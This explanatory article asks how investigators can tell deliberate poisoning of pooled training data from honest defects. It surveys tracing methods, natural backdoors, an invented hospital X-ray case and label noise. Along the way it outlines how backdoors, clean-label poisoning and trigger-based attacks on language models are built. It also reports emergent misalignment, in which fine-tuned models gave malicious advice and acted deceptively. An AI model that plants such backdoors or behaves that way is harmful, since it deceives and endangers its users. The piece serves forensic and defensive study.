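# Distinguishing deliberate poisoning from honest defects in contributed training data

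## What tracing a fault to one contributor shows and leaves open

Data poisoning is deliberately adding, changing or selecting training data so that a model trained on them misbehaves. The risk is greatest when several organisations supply the data, because no single party knows everything the data contain. When a model trained on such data goes wrong, investigators can often identify the records that caused the fault and the contributor (the person or organisation that supplied them). This does not show whether the contributor intended the fault. A hospital can mislabel X-rays by accident, and the resulting model may look sabotaged. An honest defect is a fault in contributed data that the contributor did not intend, including one caused by carelessness.

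### How several parties train one model

In the usual example, a hospital may have too few X-rays to train a good diagnostic model, and privacy rules often stop it from sharing them.

In federated learning, the data stay on the contributors' own machines. A central server sends the current model to the contributors, who each train it a little further on their own data and send back an update, the resulting change in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The server combines the updates, often by simple averaging, applies the result to the shared model and starts the next round. The experiments in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) ran for between 1,000 and 2,000 rounds. The contributors may not trust the server. *DataGuard* (2026), a design for private training hardware, assumes that its operator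 might try to extract patients' details.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes another arrangement. The hospitals send their raw images over encrypted channels into an enclave, a hardware-protected area that processes data without letting the machine's operator or the other parties see it. Only the finished model comes out, and it can come with an attestation of which organisations contributed data and how the training ran. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, can do a similar job without an enclave. Each contributor splits its data into scrambled shares and spreads them over several servers, which train the model jointly although none of them can read a record.

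These arrangements protect patients, but they also prevent anyone from checking the data for anything odd. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, note that the usual methods of cleaning training data do not directly apply when the data are private. An attestation does not help much, since it identifies the contributors without verifying their labels.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In a well-known example, a road-sign model classifies stop signs correctly unless they have a yellow sticker, in which case it classifies them as speed-limit signs. The attacker adds the sticker to some training images and labels them as speed-limit signs, so the model learns that the sticker predicts that label.

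Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the test images do not contain the trigger. In one experiment by Jia and colleagues, 20 of 100 contributors were attackers, and the model learned to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 84.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 83.7% with no attack, but gave the attackers' chosen label to 95.6% of images with the trigger.

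In clean-label poisoning, the attacker makes small changes to the images and leaves every record with a label that looks correct. Models can also have natural backdoors, which arise without anyone tampering with the training data.

### How Poison Forensics finds the responsible records

Tracing means finding which training records, and so which contributor, caused a given model behaviour. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents an early and influential method. It needs the model, all the training data, one misclassified input, and the model's wrong answer to that input.

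Examining records one at a time works badly, because a backdoor depends on a critical mass of poisoned records and each adds only a little. Shan and colleagues tried influence functions, an older technique for estimating the effect of single records, and got precision and recall below 69% on a simple backdoor. Their own method therefore works on groups:

1. For every training record, it computes the direction in which the parameters of the model's last layer would move if the model were to know nothing about that record, meaning that it gave every class the same probability. Records with similar directions have similar effects on the model.
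2. It splits the records into two clusters according to these directions.
3. It makes the model forget one cluster. Retraining without the cluster would be slow, so the method adjusts the existing model until it gives every class equal probability on that cluster, while holding its other answers steady. This step is called unlearning.
4. It gives the altered model the misclassified input again. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster was innocent and drops out.
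5. It repeats the process on the remaining records until it can remove nothing more. What is left is the responsible set.

The test in step 4 compares two losses. Let F be the original model, F⁻ the model after unlearning, x the input and y the wrong answer. The loss ℓ is small when a model is confident in y, so the cluster counts as innocent if

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y).

For a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10, the original loss averaged 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned an unpoisoned cluster and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned a poisoned one. The method needed about three rounds for this attack and nearly eleven for a clean-label attack whose poisoned images were much closer to the unpoisoned ones.

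Shan and colleagues tested their tracing method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each. Precision (the share of flagged records that were poison) never fell below 98.4%, and recall (the share of the responsible poison that the method found) never fell below 96.8%.

They also examined the poisoned records that the method missed. In one attack the trigger was a real pair of eyeglasses, and recall was 97.1%. Removing the missed records from training lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08% on average, whereas removing the same number of poisoned records at random lowered it by 1.02%. The missed records were as deliberate as the rest, but the method detects records by their effect, and these had hardly any.

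### What later tracing work adds

Poison Forensics requires full access to the training data, which is just what a hospital consortium may not be able to give. Jia and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, work from the updates instead. The server saves the model and the contributors' updates at intervals during training. With 100 contributors and 150 saved rounds, this took about 15 gigabytes. When a fault turns up, the server gives each contributor i a score:

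s_i = −Σ_t α_t ∇ℓ(x, y; w_t) · g_t^(i)

Here w_t is the shared model in round t, g_t^(i) is the contributor's update, α_t is the learning rate, and ∇ℓ points in the direction that makes the wrong answer y less likely. A large positive score means the contributor's updates pushed the model towards the error.

Used alone, this score leads to false accusations, because an honest contributor whose data contain many examples of class y also pushes the model towards y. A hospital that sees mostly healthy patients, for instance, would push it towards "clear". On CIFAR-10, the single score flagged between 11% and 13% of honest contributors. Jia and colleagues therefore compute a second score from an unrelated input, such as random noise labelled y. An honest contributor with many y examples scores high on both inputs, while the attacker scores high only on the attacked one. Using both scores, the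 method flagged no honest contributors on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 4% in the main tests on four other datasets. Poison Forensics, adapted to the same setting, wrongly flagged between 12.5% and 22.5% of honest contributors on CIFAR-10.

Rose and colleagues trace faults inside secure multi-party computation, which reveals a ranking of contributors but none of their records. They score each contributor by averaging only the scores of its most suspicious records, because a few poisoned records would barely change an average over thousands of clean ones. With one malicious contributor out of ten, their method identified the culprit in 99.8% of tests on a simple backdoor, but in only half of the tests on a clean-label attack called Witches' Brew. When four contributors split the Witches' Brew poison, the method caught none of them.

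More recent work extends tracing to language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned with the letters "TY" as a trigger. Its method found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while older gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned texts were very similar. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers systems that look up texts in a database before they answer. Its tracer retrieves the texts most relevant to the query, identifies those responsible for the wrong answer, and repeats until no poisoned text remains near the top of the results.

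*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out a practical limit on tracing faults in code completion models. Tracing in federated learning typically relies on gradient information stored during training, and nobody has kept it for these models. A consortium that wants to be able to trace faults has to plan for tracing before anything goes wrong.

### Why a traced fault is not yet a deliberate one

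Tracing establishes which records caused the harm, but not why those records were there. The experiments above could not have tested the reason, because the researchers planted all the poison themselves. The 98.4% is therefore precision at finding planted poison. None of these experiments included a model whose fault came from records contributed in good faith, so they give no estimate of how often tracing leads to an honest contributor.

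In related checks, Shan and colleagues tested their method on 100 ordinary errors per task, along with evasion attacks, in which someone doctors the input and leaves the training data alone. The method attributed none of these to poisoning. Jia and colleagues found that an adapted version of their method correctly classified 49 of 50 ordinary errors as unrelated to an attack. These results are useful, but scattered errors of this kind have no compact group of training records behind them. A hospital that accidentally mislabels every image from one scanner creates such a group. Making the model unlearn that group removes the error, which is the same sign Poison Forensics uses to identify poison.

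In one of the attacks Jia and colleagues describe, the attackers added pictures of unripe bananas labelled "cucumber". A tired annotator could produce exactly the same records. The updates and scores would then also be the same, so no improvement in tracing could separate the two cases.

For the same reason, a contributor called "malicious" in this literature may not have intended harm. The formal definition in Jia and colleagues begins with what malicious contributors aim to do, but the inequalities used in the proofs concern only losses. Roughly, a malicious contributor's update leaves the model more inclined to the wrong answer than an honest one's does. A well-meaning hospital with badly labelled images could fit that description, as could a genuine contributor whose machines an attacker has taken over, whom the paper expressly counts as malicious. Rose and colleagues assume that benign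 records do not pull strongly towards the observed error, and they set their threshold for accusation using models trained on clean data. An honest defect violates that assumption, and the threshold is not calibrated for it.

Shan and colleagues do not claim to have proved intent. They warn that an attacker could stage a misclassification to frame an innocent data provider. They say blame requires reliable records of where the data came from, and that a person should confirm the finding before anyone makes a lasting decision.

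### The rival explanations

Suppose that tracing has ended at one contributor's records. At least eight explanations are still open.

- Deliberate poisoning by the contributor: the contributor adds, changes or selects data on purpose so that the model misbehaves. A hospital's managers might order false labels to discredit a model that competes with their own product.
- Tampering by an insider or intruder: someone alters the data without the contributor's authority. This could be a resentful technician, or a stranger with a stolen password.
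- An innocent carrier: the contributor unknowingly passes on data that someone else poisoned, for example in a public image collection that it added to its own.
- Low-effort fabrication: someone hands in invented or random data to save work or earn pay, with no aim of changing the model. A contractor paid per image might mark a whole batch "clear" without opening it.
- Label noise: the ordinary process of labelling produces wrong labels, as when a radiologist overlooks a faint pneumonia.
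- Sampling bias: the records differ systematically from the population they are meant to represent. A hospital might send only images from intensive care for a model that will serve all patients.
- Distribution shift: data sources or periods differ in what the records contain or how they relate to their labels. A new scanner may change the contrast, or two hospitals may draw the line for pneumonia in different places.
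- Careless collection: the contributor gathers or prepares data without reasonable checks. An export script might write "clear" wherever a radiologist's report has not yet arrived.

The explanations can overlap. The faulty export script is a case of careless collection, and it produces wrong labels, which may affect only one kind of image. Low-effort fabrication is hard to classify because the contractor is dishonest about his work but isn't trying to manipulate the model. Recklessness falls between carelessness and poisoning. A reckless contributor consciously ignores a known risk that the data are harmful but doesn't intend the harm.

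### Three questions to keep apart

People who ask whether a contributor "poisoned the model" are usually asking three questions at once: whether the data had a defect, whether someone caused it on purpose to make the model misbehave, and whether that person was acting for the contributor.

A fault is deliberate poisoning by the contributor only when the answer to all three questions is yes. There may be no defect, as with the honest contributors that the single score flagged only because they held many examples of one class. Label noise is a defect, but nobody intended it. With the stolen password, somebody intended the defect, but the contributor was a victim.

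Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Experts can look for a defect by re-examining the records. Purpose is harder to establish because it depends on how the records were made or changed. To find out whom a person was acting for, an investigator has to know who had access to the data and who instructed them.

### The hospital case

The following case and its numbers are invented. Five hospitals pool 200,000 chest X-rays, 20,000 of them from Hospital C, to train a model that detects pneumonia. After the model goes into use, doctors notice that it misses pneumonia whenever an X-ray has a small marker in the corner.

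Tracing leads to 400 images from Hospital C, all with the marker. They make up 2% of C's contribution and 0.2% of the whole pool. C had labelled 380 of them "clear" and 20 "pneumonia". The consortium then has the 400 images re-read blind, by readers who do not know the original labels:

| Original label | Re-reading finds pneumonia | Re-reading finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 220 | 160 | 380 |
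| Pneumonia | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

Of the 400 marked images, 220 (55%) have wrong labels. Among C's other 19,600 images, 392 (2%) do. At that rate, about eight of the marked images would have wrong labels. In all 220 errors, an image showing pneumonia is labeled "clear".

If the re-reading is sound, there was a serious defect. C's usual rate of labelling mistakes does not account for it, so something must have affected the marked images in particular. That could be a person who wanted the model to fail, or a fault in how C handled the images from one machine or ward. Nobody yet knows who or what assigned the 220 wrong labels, or how the marker got onto the images.

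## Backdoor-like behaviour that arises from honest data

The marker on Hospital C's X-rays works like a trigger, but a model can learn to depend on such a mark without any attack. A model learns whatever patterns in the training data help predict the label, and honest data contain many patterns unrelated to the task.

### Why the data alone cannot show where a pattern came from

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the clean data or the attack. Earlier work had mostly treated poisoned records as outliers, an approach borrowed from statistics. This works when we know what the clean data should look like, for instance that they follow a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

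Two demonstrations use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and kept the correct labels. Models trained on the result were more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The altered pictures were fairly realistic, and hats already occur in ImageNet, though rarely. In the second, the researchers did not change the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ordinary model answer "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10.

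Their definitions make the difficulty plain. A feature is a function φ that takes an input x and returns 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. "Has cat ears" is a feature, and so is "has a red square in the corner". The support of a feature is the set of training records that have it:

Φ(S) = {(x, y) ∈ S : φ(x) = 1}

Here S is the training set and y is a record's label. The definition does not refer to how a record came to have the feature. As with the bananas labelled "cucumber", an algorithm that sees only the files must return the same result whether a saboteur or a scanner stamped the images. Inspecting the scanner might show which of them did.

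### What existing defences assume

Since detection needs assumptions, Khaddaj and colleagues examined what each main family of defences assumes and how an attacker could get round it. Honest data can break the same assumptions, as the right-hand column shows.

| What the defence assumes | How an attack gets round it | Honest data that cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean records form separate groups in the model's internal representations | An attacker who knows the defence makes the groups overlap | Images from one unusual scanner may form their own group |
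| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat | A scanner's stamp is also a small patch |
| Poisoned records do not improve the model's accuracy on clean data | Some clean-label attacks use records that do | Accidentally mislabelled images do not improve it either |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy, so the model can do without any small group of records | Many useful features are rare, so the defence can guarantee safety only against a few poisoned records | A rare disease may appear in only a handful of images |

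### Is the trigger the strongest feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Strength means how much one more record with the feature changes the model. Let f(z; S′) be the margin by which a model trained on the subset S′ favours the label of record z. They average this margin over the records z that have the feature, and over random subsets that leave out z and contain exactly k records with the feature:

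g_φ(k) = E[ f(z; S′) | |Φ(S′)| = k, z ∉ S′ ]

The strength of the feature at k is the gain from one further record:

s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because a few more pictures of it quickly improve a model's answers on that breed, whereas more pictures with grass in them hardly matter. A working backdoor has to be strong at some point as poisoned records are added, because the model ignores the trigger when there are none and responds to it when they are all there. The assumption is stricter, since it requires the trigger to be stronger, at a chosen value of k, than every other feature with equally many records, by a margin of at least δ.

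To detect poison, the method estimates how much each training record raises or lowers the model's output on every other record. It then searches for groups whose members strongly raise one another's outputs, and removes the 10% of records that appear most often in such groups. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1.5% poisoned images, the original model correctly classified 19.9% of images with the trigger. After removal and retraining, the model correctly classified about 85% of them, and its accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points. The method takes a lot of computation, as each experiment involved training 100,000 models on random subsets of the data.

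The assumption held in seven of the eight attacks tested. It failed in one that poisoned 5% of the images, apparently because even a random half of the data contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference. Using smaller subsets solved the problem.

All eight tests involved planted triggers, but the strongest feature in a dataset can also arise honestly. C labelled 380 of its 400 marked images "clear", so during training the marker predicted "clear" 95% of the time. The correlation would have been just as strong if a scanner had printed the marker, and the method would probably flag the images in either case. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, arguing that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one. That makes sense for someone who wants to clean a model, but it doesn't help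 someone who needs to assign blame.

### How common natural backdoors are

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for natural backdoors in 56 models that they downloaded from the internet and assumed to be clean. Forty were image classifiers, 14 were language models and two analysed computer programs. They searched for patterns of the same form as those used in 20 known types of planted attack. They adjusted each pattern step by step until adding it to a sample of inputs pushed the model towards a chosen wrong answer. For images, a pattern counted only if it was no larger than its planted equivalent.

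The study found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. The best of three popular scanners built for planted backdoors found 65. One natural trigger is a patch of roughly 22 by 22 pixels, which covers 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for a planted patch used for comparison. The smaller patch made a standard image classifier put 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in the same wrong class. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

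Tao and colleagues conclude that the composition of the dataset is the main cause of this backdoor-like behaviour, and that model design and training procedure matter less. They constructed patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 models, then tried them on models with different designs trained on the same images. Most of the patterns still succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. This evidence is indirect because the experiment did not change the data.

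WaNet, an attack that warps the whole image very slightly, had no natural equivalent. The closest natural patterns succeeded only 31.5% of the time on average, compared with 88.3% for patches. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such warping in real pictures. The form of a trigger can therefore be evidence of its origin. A small patch is weak evidence of tampering because ordinary models are sensitive to many such patches. A pattern that no known camera, scanner or editing program produces is more suspicious.

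Hospital C's marker is visible on 400 training images, whereas these natural backdoors need not appear in the training images, because Tao and colleagues computed them from finished models. Their results show that a model's sensitivity to a pattern is not enough reason to suspect anyone, but they don't measure how often a visible mark in the data is innocent.

### Natural and planted triggers in language models

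*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared planted and natural triggers in language models for code. When the models had to spot faulty code, planted triggers succeeded almost every time. Natural triggers succeeded on average 68% of the time in one model, 38% in another and 6% in a third. In two larger models that summarised code, natural triggers succeeded on average between 5% and 7% of the time. All of these models are small by today's standards.

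They also measured how far a trigger shifts the model's internal representation of a piece of code. In a model with a planted backdoor, the shift stayed at about 1 or below for the first seven of twelve layers, jumped to 6.66 in the eighth and reached 7.82 in the last. Natural triggers in a clean model produced a shift that grew gradually from 0.97 to 2.82, and inputs containing them stayed mixed in with ordinary ones. Tao and colleagues found a similar difference in image models, where a filter designed to catch planted triggers let most natural ones through.

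A sharp jump in the later layers could come from honest data as well as from tampering. The planted triggers probably stood out because the training data repeatedly paired them with one answer, and a scanner's stamp that nearly always appears with "clear" would teach a model the same association. Chen and colleagues did not test a mark of that kind. Until someone does, it is safer to treat a jump as a sign of a concentrated group of records, whoever produced them.

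A natural trigger can arise from programmers' ordinary choices of variable names. One trigger for a code search model included the word "filename", which was unusually common in code that matched searches about files. With the full trigger, a piece of code ranked on average 31% of the way down the list of results, compared with 41% when "filename" was removed. Removing other words generally mattered much less. In a separate test, changing the training settings also made little difference.

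Studies of larger language models have not found a clear internal sign that a behaviour was planted either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined models of up to 24 billion parameters with planted triggers that switch the output language. It compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. The two groups shared three to six heads, depending on the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the trigger's signal is separate from ordinary language information in the middle layers, but that the final layer treats the two alike.

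### Marks left by one honest source

The closest parallels to Hospital C are image collections in which an honest source left a mark on the images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) examines a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the corner naming their source, and the classifier relied on it to identify horses. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier label the picture as a horse. The tag worked like a backdoor trigger, although it was there only to credit the source.

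*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) reports a similar problem in X-rays. A neural network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, partly from the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. About 34% of the images from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at another, so a model that identified the hospital could predict the diagnosis fairly well without using any information from the lungs.

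In both cases, the mark had an innocent origin and the labels could all have been correct, but the model still learned a misleading association between them. Hospital C's case is harder to explain as an honest defect, because a scanner's stamp could explain the marker but not the 220 wrong labels. An innocent explanation has to cover both, perhaps with a single cause, such as a machine that stamps its images and sends them through a faulty labelling process.

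### When a narrow flaw causes broad harm

Language models can also misbehave in ways that seem far worse than the flaw in their data. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, published by Betley and colleagues in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned models (trained them further) on insecure code written in response to requests that had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to programming. This behaviour, known as emergent misalignment, did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

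A software company that donates its own carelessly written code might therefore cause harm that looks like sabotage. But this may not happen easily. The experiment used 6,000 insecure examples that researchers had assembled for the purpose, and a real company's code would be more mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that when correct and incorrect data were mixed, the effect depended on the share of incorrect examples. In a model that had learned from insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples removed the effect completely.

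Ordinary data can also weaken a model's safety training. In an earlier study that Reddy and colleagues describe, researchers selected 100 harmless examples whose effect on the model's parameters resembled that of harmful ones. After fine-tuning on them, attempts to get harmful answers out of the model succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. A disproportionate number of the selected examples were lists, bullet points and maths questions. Reddy and colleagues applied a similar selection to a dataset of about 940,000 examples and removed a fifth of it, including records of failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems. A contributor's arithmetic exercises could therefore come top of a tracing list even though the contributor had done nothing wrong.

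Researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the competing explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, so existing results cannot show which is right. It also cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that many claims about harmful data overlook simple training settings such as the learning rate. If a consortium's model is badly misaligned, the party that trained it may have contributed to the problem, as well as the party that supplied the data.

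The harm can also differ from what a real attacker wanted. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a language model so that it would classify any film review containing the word "Trump" as negative. They then adapted the model to an unrelated task, sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories. The adapted model put 99.88% of the entries containing the trigger under "Animal". Asking who stood to gain from that mistake would not help an investigator.

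### How few records are enough

Hospital C's marked images make up only 0.2% of the pool, but a saboteur would not necessarily have sent more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give good reason to think so in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and partner universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish, and was meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

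The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this gave them no extra protection. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

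Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The study did not cover image classifiers, so the figure of 250 does not apply to X-rays. But a small share of the data can probably be enough to create a backdoor there too, so a fault's small size is no reason to call it an accident.

A small number of bad documents is no reason to call the problem an attack, since a broken export program that garbled 250 documents in the same way might do as much damage as an attacker. Attackers do have a reason to keep the number low, because they want to avoid notice, while an accident affects however many records passed through the faulty program.

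### Changes that are hard to explain innocently

Clean-label poisoning leaves a different kind of trace. The attacker keeps the change δ to an image x within some limit ε at every pixel:

x′ = x + δ, with |δ_j| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe several ways to choose δ. In feature collision, the attacker adjusts the image until the model's internal representation of it is close to that of a target, such as a particular photograph the attacker wants misclassified. The attacker can also surround the target with several poisoned images. In gradient matching, used in the Witches' Brew attack, the attacker chooses the changes so that training on the poisoned images moves the model's parameters in the direction that produces the desired mistake.

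In a test cited by Han and colleagues, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images of this type. Once experts have confirmed a few cases, the rest are easier to find. SAGE, which starts from a small set of verified clean and poisoned images, found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in each CIFAR-10 test of attacks without a trigger.

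Random damage is very unlikely to produce such changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a change to it is a direction in a 3,072-dimensional space. A random direction is typically almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance, with a cosine of about 1/√3072, or 0.02. Accidental damage would have to align with the same mistake in image after image, despite these odds. If investigators have the unaltered originals, they can isolate the changes and compare their effect with that of random changes of the same size. If the real changes push the model towards one error far more strongly, someone almost certainly computed them, though not necessarily the contributor, who may have copied the images from somewhere else.

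Compression and invisible watermarking also leave small, systematic changes in images, so investigators have to rule them out first. Compression alters every image according to a fixed rule, and anyone with the original can compress it again and check whether the same changes appear. Invisible watermarks spread a faint pattern across the picture to identify its owner. They are harder to rule out because an attacker can use the same technique. One of the attacks that Tao and colleagues studied hides a string of text in an image as faint noise. A real watermark should match the owner's software and appear on the owner's other pictures, whatever they show.

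The last exception is software that protects artists. Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago, make small changes to a picture that cause AI models to misread it. Glaze disguises an artist's style. Nightshade is meant to damage models whose developers take artwork without permission, so its changes are poison, but the artist did not aim them at any particular consortium. A contributor who collected such pictures from the web could submit them without knowing they had been altered. This is unlikely in a medical consortium, because few people would use these tools on medical images.

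### Telling an artefact from an inserted trigger

A visible mark like Hospital C's needs different checks. It could be a collection artefact, left by the way the data were gathered, or a trigger that someone inserted. Four questions help to tell which it is.

Investigators can check whether a suspicious mark on an X-ray also appears in the hospital's own archive, which often holds copies made long before the consortium existed. If the mark is on those earlier copies, nobody added it to influence the shared model. If it is missing from the archive, either a program or a person added it later, during copying or export. This check is reliable only if nobody has altered the archive, which investigators have to establish from records and logs.

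Investigators can check whether the mark appears on every record from the same device, whatever the label. An honest artefact depends on the machine, the ward or the software version, whereas an attacker adds a trigger to records where it will teach the model the wrong answer. This check requires all the images from the device, including those the hospital never contributed. Comparing marked and unmarked images across the whole hospital can mislead, because a portable machine in intensive care is used on more patients with pneumonia than the one in the outpatient clinic.

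If a mark has a known function, that function explains why the mark exists. The tag on the horse photographs named their source, and the metal token on an X-ray usually shows left or right. The lack of a known function is only weak evidence of poisoning, because dust and dead pixels have no function either. A careful attacker would also choose a mark that looks as if it belonged there.

The hospital may have used the same images for its own research or sent them to a disease registry. If the mark is on those copies too, it was probably not meant for the consortium's model. A mark that appears only on the consortium's copies is suspicious, although separate export programs could also explain the difference.

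All four questions have the same weakness. An attacker can use a mark that already appears in the data, as Khaddaj and colleagues used hats, and mislabel some of the images that have it. The mark would pass every check because it really is an artefact, but the labels could still be poisoned.

### What each explanation predicts for Hospital C

Nobody has yet put these questions to Hospital C. At least three explanations are possible, and they predict different answers:

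| What to check | Honest artefact plus a labelling fault | Marker inserted as a trigger | Existing marker used as a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's original archive | Marker present, or an export program adds it | Marker absent | Marker present |
| Other images from the same machine | Marked, whatever the diagnosis | Mostly unmarked | Marked, whatever the diagnosis |
| Function of the marker | Probably known to C's technicians | None, or an imitation of a real one | Probably known to C's technicians |
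| C's other uses of the images | Marker present, possibly with the same wrong labels | Marker absent | Marker present, with correct labels |

Only the last row separates an honest artefact from an existing marker that someone exploited. If C's own research files contain the same 220 wrong labels, the mistake probably happened before anyone prepared data for the consortium. If those files have the right labels, the labels were changed on the way to the consortium, though a faulty program could still have changed them.

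The re-reading gives some early hints. A machine that stamps every image would produce marked images like the 160 that C correctly labelled "clear". An attacker would not need them, but might mark some healthy patients' X-rays as camouflage or to strengthen the link between the marker and "clear". The 20 marked images that C correctly labelled "pneumonia" weaken the backdoor, so an attacker would have little reason to include them except to make the errors look natural. If the errors were innocent, these 20 could be cases that the labelling fault did not affect.

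The share of pneumonia among the marked images is also strikingly high, at 240 out of 400 (60%). This could be because the portable machine was used for very ill patients, or because an attacker chose X-rays that showed pneumonia in order to label them falsely as "clear". If the innocent explanation is right, C's remaining images from the same machine should show a similar share of pneumonia and also have the marker. If they do, the marker needs no further explanation, and investigators can concentrate on the 220 wrong labels.

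## Wrong labels: annotation error, careless work and deliberate flipping

The backdoor depends on the 220 images that show pneumonia but are labelled "clear", however the marker got onto Hospital C's X-rays. Wrong labels, or label noise, are a very common defect in training data. An attacker can also produce them easily, because changing a label takes little skill and leaves the image as it was. Changing labels deliberately, usually from one chosen class to another, is called label flipping.

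### Noise and poisoning as formal models

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey of the theory, distinguishes noise from poisoning by how records are selected. Under noise, chance determines which records can go wrong, as if by a weighted coin toss for each one. Under poisoning, an adversary chooses the records and can make up to a fixed number of changes.

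Label noise in the formal sense can still be dishonest. In what Diochnos calls malicious classification noise, the labels open to change are selected at random, and an adversary then decides what to write for them. A crowd worker who deliberately mislabels whatever images the platform happens to send him would roughly fit this description.

An attacker who can choose which records to mislabel needs to change far fewer labels than one who can't. Diochnos considers a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. With enough data, this learner can cope with malicious classification noise, in which the attacker can't choose the records, at any rate below one half. In Diochnos's example of an attacker who can choose, the inputs fall into groups, and the learner gives every input in a group the same label. The attacker picks groups that together make up a share ε of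 all inputs and changes just over half of the labels in each. The learner then gets all of those groups wrong, although only slightly more than ε/2 of the labels have changed. Making the model fail on 1% of inputs would require changing little more than 0.5% of the labels.

Noise models also differ in what the chance of an error depends on. Let X be the image, Y its true class, Ỹ the recorded label and K the number of classes. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, write the chance that an image of class i gets label j as

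T_ij(X) = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X).

- In uniform noise, every image has the same chance η of a wrong label, and all wrong labels are equally likely: T_ij(X) = η/(K − 1) for every j other than i.
- In class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the true class but not on the particular image: T_ij(X) = T_ij. Trucks may become cars more often than they become frogs, but every truck runs the same risk.
- In instance-dependent noise, T_ij(X) varies with the image itself. A faint pneumonia is easier to miss than an extensive one.

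### What honest errors look like

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions. Five paid workers then checked each flagged record, or a sample of the flagged records in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

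Error rates across the ten datasets averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. Datasets that relied more on automated collection generally had more errors. Hospital C's usual rate of 2% would be unremarkable among these datasets, although none of them contains X-rays.

Even a confirmed error can be debatable. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 ImageNet images, but the workers who reviewed them agreed on a single better label for only 1,428. For 597 images, most workers thought the original label and the algorithm's suggestion were both right. For the rest, they either rejected both labels or could not agree.

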